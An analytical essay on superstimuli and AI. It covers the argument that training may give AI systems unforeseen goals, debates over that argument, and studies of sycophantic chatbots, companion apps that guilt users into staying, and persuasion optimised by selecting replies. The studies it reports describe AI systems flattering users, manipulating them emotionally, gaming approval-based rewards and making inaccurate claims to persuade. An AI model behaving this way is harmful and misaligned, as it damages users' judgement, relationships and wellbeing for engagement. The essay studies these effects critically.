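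It is hard to tell whether people enjoy something or only want it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine still showed pleasure when sugar touched their tongues, although they would not go and get food. Wanting and liking can therefore occur separately, and a product might increase wanting alone. Hall's participants ate far more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet, though they rated the two about equally pleasant. A person who spends an evening on a game has shown that they wanted to play, but to judge whether the game is harmless, one would also have to ask whether they enjoyed it and what they gave up.

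### From ice cream to artificial minds

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) also began the argument that brought the word into debates about AI. An adaptation-executer is an organism that carries out evolved responses without aiming at the reproductive success that shaped them. Yudkowsky credited the idea to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A person who wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies because ancestors who liked sugar left more children, and the liking persists even where sugar makes people fat and less likely to find a partner. Yudkowsky compared a taste bud to a screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a different kind of screw.

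In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that if an artificial mind lacked even one important part of human values, the future it steered could be worth almost nothing to us. He called this the fragility of value. His best-known example is boredom. A powerful mind that cared about pleasant experiences but didn't dislike repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

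Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combined these ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they ended up liking ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Training an AI to be helpful may likewise give it preferences that nobody foresaw.

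*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why training might do this. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct and do not plan for winter, because the urge to hoard evolved long before brains that could understand winter. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water and ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent. Pleasure in sweetness was also easier to evolve than pleasure tied to a concept of nutrition. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI model's parameters step by step to improve its score, similarly tends to strengthen whatever works soonest. The training data may not distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, because an AI that helps people and one that gets people to say it helped can earn the same ratings.

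In the 2007 post, the danger is to the person eating the candy bar, but in the 2025 book the AI takes the eater's place and humans take evolution's, so the danger is to those who did the training. The AI might be perfectly satisfied with its own equivalent of sucralose. Ice cream is evidence that training gives an AI unforeseen tastes, but not for the other claim the argument needs, that a world arranged to suit those tastes would have no room for people.

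### Bear fat with honey

Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example, writing that it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. A commenter pointed out that hunter-gatherers had honey and animal fat and could have poured one over the other. Equal parts make a mixture of 41% sugar and 50% fat, whereas ice cream is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat. A mixture of 30% honey and 70% fat contains more of all three than ice cream, with about 0.1% salt against 0.08%.

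Yudkowsky conceded the point and recast the argument. He said that people prefer ice cream to a food their ancestors could have made, even though the ice cream has less sugar and fat, and that this preference depends on details such as the ice cream being frozen. He concluded that nobody could easily have predicted the preference. In the book, aliens who had studied human evolution would expect people to love bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes.

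The new version is a better argument about AI, but it has less to do with superstimuli. If people's favourite foods were just the ones with the most sugar and fat, the aliens would have guessed right. Ice cream may still exaggerate some cue that also depends on texture and temperature. One commenter suggested that cold dulls sweetness, so people can eat more sugar before it tastes sickly. That would explain why melted ice cream tastes too sweet.

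In November 2025 a participant in a writing residency in Berkeley bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it with honey and salt. About ten people tried it, and six rated it and ice cream out of ten in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5. The raters had volunteered to eat bear fat, were comparing it with their memory of ice cream, and may have enjoyed the novelty, so the result shows only that some people like bear fat served this way very much.

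Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets don't sell it, and asked why investors weren't betting on it if a third of people preferred it to ice cream. Others answered that bears are hard to farm and that beef fat, the obvious substitute, is waxy at room temperature. Sales depend on supply, storage and habit as well as taste, so they are weak evidence about which food people would like best. Another commenter thought that with a little effort the aliens could have made a better prediction. Noticing that humans keep cattle and feel sick after eating a lot of pure fat, they could have predicted something made from cream and plant sugar. Someone challenged that commenter to make a similar prediction without already knowing the outcome.

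Falk Lieder, commenting on an essay by Robin Hanson, argued that failures of this kind are predictable. Any mind with limited resources will have detectors for useful things, the detectors will check only a few features, and something new that shares those features will set them off. Developers could use this to look for likely failures in advance. Erich Grunewald answered that the argument works for ice cream and contraception but would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. Both can be right, since we can expect a detector to misfire without knowing what will trigger it. Testing an AI on many unusual inputs would then find some of its unintended preferences and miss others.

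### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that ice cream isn't an example of training gone wrong. A person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reward is supposed to work. Evolution only built the reward system and had no control over what people encountered during their lives. Developers choose both the training data and the rewards, so Pope argued that they can avoid this failure by not rewarding bad behaviour.

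One reply was that this amounts to telling developers to use the correct reward, which is the hard part. Pope agreed that it isn't easy, especially when another trained model supplies the rewards. Another reply was that an AI will eventually act in situations its developers did not choose, and if it keeps learning there, its developers are in much the same position as evolution. Another commenter suggested a partial remedy: stop the AI from learning after deployment, collect the unexpected cases and retrain it on them under supervision. This would prevent new tastes from forming unnoticed but would not reveal any that the original training had already produced.

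Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They therefore think training resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution. For example, someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

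Barnett and colleagues are right that developers have much finer control than evolution had. But developers can adjust every parameter without knowing what the parameters represent, and two networks with different goals can behave identically on the training data. Barnett and colleagues themselves name flattering users and cheating on the measure of success as plausible risks, because current systems already do both. In both cases, a model has learned something its developers did not intend. They add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite looks human rather than alien. A commenter replied that this is little comfort, because a single human with superhuman abilities and ordinary selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

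Their stronger complaint is that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that could be tested on existing systems. A commenter defended reasoning ahead of the evidence, because some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable AIs. That is possible, but researchers could test the claim about stray tastes before superintelligence exists. They could train models on data that fits two different goals and see which one each model pursues when the goals conflict.

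In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that the argument proves too much, because human descendants will also change through selection and training. If no one can predict what a changed mind will want, and powerful minds with unpredictable wants kill weaker ones, then people today should fear their own distant descendants as much as AI. Some people told him that AI will change faster, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He answered that culture also changes quickly and makes people very pliable.

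A better reply than speed is that human descendants will probably inherit much the same brains and reward systems, unless they redesign them, and most will grow up among people who care about them. An AI inherits none of this directly and gets its human values, if it has any, from text and training. Selection can also work well under supervision. Another commenter on Hanson's essay quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who notes that people bred most dogs to be friendly and largely succeeded. But breeders started from a social mammal and have always been able to overpower the dogs.

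Hanson also expects joy to be common among minds of many kinds, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy only if people carefully built it to. If Hanson is right, a future run by AIs with strange tastes could contain a great deal of happiness, which would count against the claim that such a future would be worth almost nothing. That happiness would still not be enough by the standard Yudkowsky sets in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*.

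## AI systems as makers of superstimuli

The ice cream argument is about an AI with strange preferences, but an AI system can also make superstimuli for people by producing whatever they respond to most. A confectioner tries only the recipes they can think of, while an optimised system can arrive at something no designer would have tried. It needs only a source of variations and a measure of the response, such as a rating, the length of a visit or a change of opinion. Its developers may not know why the result works.

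Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a simple search of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one predicted to change their mind the most.

A small calculation shows what such a search does when people respond to two things at once. Suppose that replies vary in usefulness u and flattery f, that the two are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let

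approval = u + f

The highest-rated of 12 replies then has an average approval of 2.3, half from usefulness and half from flattery. It is 1.15 standard deviations more useful than a typical reply, but choosing for usefulness alone would raise that to 1.63. If flattery did as much harm as usefulness did good, the chosen reply would be no better for the user than a random one, although people would like it far more.

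### Two early versions of the worry

In December 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wrote in a post collected on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page that even an AI built to help people might corrupt their values, for example by offering more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction. An AI trying to find out what people like most could in effect be searching for adversarial examples, inputs that a trained system gets badly wrong. Dai also expected some AIs to manipulate people on purpose, and thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily check whether a target's views have changed, while defenders have to tell manipulation from useful information.

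One commenter replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and that reasoning has worked well far outside the ancestral environment. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction and doubted that the check would still work under strong optimisation. Another commenter asked what it would mean to fool someone's values, since there is no outside answer to compare them with. People do sometimes regret and reject their earlier choices, which gives a partial answer.

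Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, avoided this difficulty by simulating an agent whose needs are known. The agent lives on a grid and has the five needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. It always attends to its lowest unmet need. Each useful square satisfies one need at a particular rate and has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent. The agent remembers the squares it has found, returns to the most salient one for its current need and stays until that need is fully met or a lower one becomes urgent. All its needs slowly become unmet again.

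In the supportive version of the grid, a square's salience is proportional to how well it satisfies the need. The adversarial version adds squares for belonging that are more salient but satisfy the need more slowly. A square that works at a quarter of the usual rate keeps the agent there at least four times as long, unless a lower need interrupts, leaving less time for esteem and self-actualisation. Over 40 runs, agents in the adversarial version met fewer needs on average, and fewer still as Lehman lowered the rate. They also spent more time on the squares, which a company would record as engagement.

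Lehman then started from the supportive grid and let an optimiser change the number, salience and rate of the belonging squares. When the optimiser maximised engagement, engagement and the number of needs met rose together at first but later diverged, and the search ended with many attractive squares that satisfied very little. Maximising the number of needs met instead produced squares that were both attractive and satisfying.

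The results follow from the assumptions, as Lehman acknowledges. In particular, the agent never learns that the tempting squares are poor value, while people often learn this about products. The simulation therefore can't show that real systems harm anyone. Calling a real product a harmful superstimulus requires evidence that it exaggerates a cue, that the cue no longer tracks its target, and that the product causes harm.

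### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users because its training rewarded approval. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a reward model to predict their choices, and adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. If people slightly prefer agreement, the reward model learns this preference and the training amplifies it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed a set of such preferences and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose.

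OpenAI saw the effect in its own product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. Users in a small trial had liked the update. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

The best measurements come from Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

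This fits the superstimulus account well. The cue is agreement, and the target is being right. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement from chatbots with agreement from the natural source, other people. If a friend agrees with you 80% of the time when you are right and 40% of the time when you are wrong, the friend's agreement doubles the odds that you are right. If a chatbot's rates are 95% and 90%, its agreement raises the odds by only about 6%, but it may feel just as good. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the experiments measured what people intended to do after short conversations.

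Flattery can also make people rely on a model more. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.

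### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, treat flattery as a form of what they call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI gets its reward in a way its developers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social and relational cues to shape what a person wants or perceives. This brings the AI short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms the person's long-term wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone intending it.

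They also include emotional appeals that stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for such appeals in six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps to be manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others that the companion would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

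The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. The most effective was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. People who saw it sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but the ratio is large because hardly anyone stayed after the neutral farewell, and the extra time was only 82 seconds.

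The hint kept people writing by making them curious, and some of the extra messages after the other farewells came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. Many people replied out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose users in the long run.

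The hint imitates a natural cue, since a friend who says "one more thing" usually has something to tell you. It isn't clear whether the hint exaggerates that cue, because nobody measured how long people stay when a friend says the same words. The tactic also requires the user to say goodbye, and in three sets of real conversations only 12% to 23% included a goodbye.

Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had tried to stop using their apps permanently. One wanted to end her relationship with a possessive companion, and it sent messages threatening suicide, which frightened her even though she knew it was not a person. Another hesitated to delete an app after a farewell conversation. A third wanted to quit but kept going back because the characters' moving faces seemed alive.

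Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online forums and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common such scenes are. The interviews also cannot show that companies trained the companions to behave this way. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness.

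### Wanting to return without enjoying it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test, which randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or cooler AI companions. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a pattern to its internal activity, at five levels from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal).

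At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The two groups did not differ in emotional or social health.

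This resembles the separation of wanting from liking that Berridge found in rats, though sadness at parting is only a rough measure of wanting. As a behavioural measure, the study let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end, but those with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so overall. The study also lacked a randomised group that used no AI, so it does not show how having an AI companion compares with having none.

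The researchers compared how each participant's liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The most common pattern, at 45%, was a rise in both liking and wanting.

Most responses peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and the warmest version was less appealing. The gull chicks' response to thinner rods also peaked, so a peak does not rule out a superstimulus. But Kirk and colleagues did not compare the AI with a friend. A companion could be a weaker stimulus than a friend and still take up more of someone's time because it is available at three in the morning. A developer who chose the version people rated highest on the first day would still overestimate how much those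 people would enjoy it a month later.

### What loneliness surveys leave out

Surveys often find that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't. Lonely people have more reason to use companions, so this does not show that companions cause loneliness. In their paper on social reward hacking, Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness or poor relationships often come before a strong attachment to an AI.

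A survey that compares loneliness among users and non-users could make a helpful AI companion look harmful. Suppose 20% of people are lonely, and 30% of lonely people and 10% of everyone else start using a companion. If the companion has no effect, 43% of its users will be lonely, against 16% of non-users. If it cures a quarter of its lonely users, 32% of users will still be lonely, about twice the rate among non-users.

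In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but people chose how long to use it, so the result doesn't show whether heavier use made them lonelier. A better test would randomly offer some people an AI companion and others none, and measure both groups' loneliness before and after.

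*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing how a person fares with a companion to how they would have fared without it, and to how they would have fared with a more responsibly designed one. An app that comforts someone and then makes them feel guilty for leaving could leave them better off than no app would, but worse off than a more responsibly designed one would. Knox and colleagues offer several possible causes of harm as hypotheses to test, including training for engagement, commercial pressure and the fact that a digital companion never has to move away or die.

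Most companion use is much more ordinary than the worst cases. Before the four-week British trial, 33% of participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

AI companions can also help people. De Freitas's earlier research found that companions eased loneliness by making people feel heard, and some users of the companion app Replika have said that it helped them through suicidal thoughts. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, alone on a trip, sent her companion a photograph of the place and felt less lonely when it replied as if it had been there, even though she knew the visit was made up.

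### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg and Tappin's team tested a way of selecting replies as part of a larger study. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the change in agreement remained a month later.

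Larger models were more persuasive, but by only 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in scale. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 points for open models, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It added much less for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts varied less, which left less to choose from. The reward-model result supports Dai's expectation that manipulation would be easy to optimise because success is easy to measure. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, and always less than one point.

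The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. But accuracy fell, with 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

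One could describe this as a superstimulus in which the cue is the number of specific facts a speaker offers and the target is a well-founded case. A person who can cite 20 relevant facts has usually studied the subject, while a chatbot can produce 20 plausible claims for either side in minutes. But new evidence is supposed to change people's minds, and 81% of the claims in the study were accurate. Someone who changes their view a little after hearing ten new, true and relevant facts has not necessarily made a mistake, although they should allow for the facts on the other side that the chatbot left out.

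The two explanations differ over the effect of false claims. If people respond to the cue alone, an invented statistic should work as well as a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a good test. They also did not find that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims, which suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of making so many claims. A better experiment would keep the number of claims fixed, vary how many are true, and test whether false claims are less persuasive.

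Later work suggests that the number of claims matters less than it had seemed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive. For GPT-4.1, the effect on support for a policy fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

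Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with human persuaders. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. This is weak evidence that an artificial stimulus beat the natural one, because the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A fairer comparison would be with a well-informed person who had the same amount of time.

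Facts also seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the chatbot to use facts was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with a rise of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies was the best at getting signatures, with a rise of 23.7 points.

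The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, so they were mostly getting sympathisers to act. Doorstep canvassers do much the same, and explaining the effect doesn't require an exaggerated cue. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so these results may not carry over to harder decisions.

People seek out candy bars and games on their own, but researchers paid the participants in the persuasion experiments, and both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that many people would otherwise choose to have such conversations. An AI companion could remove this obstacle, because its users already come back every day and people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. Testing this would require measuring persuasion within relationships that have lasted for months.
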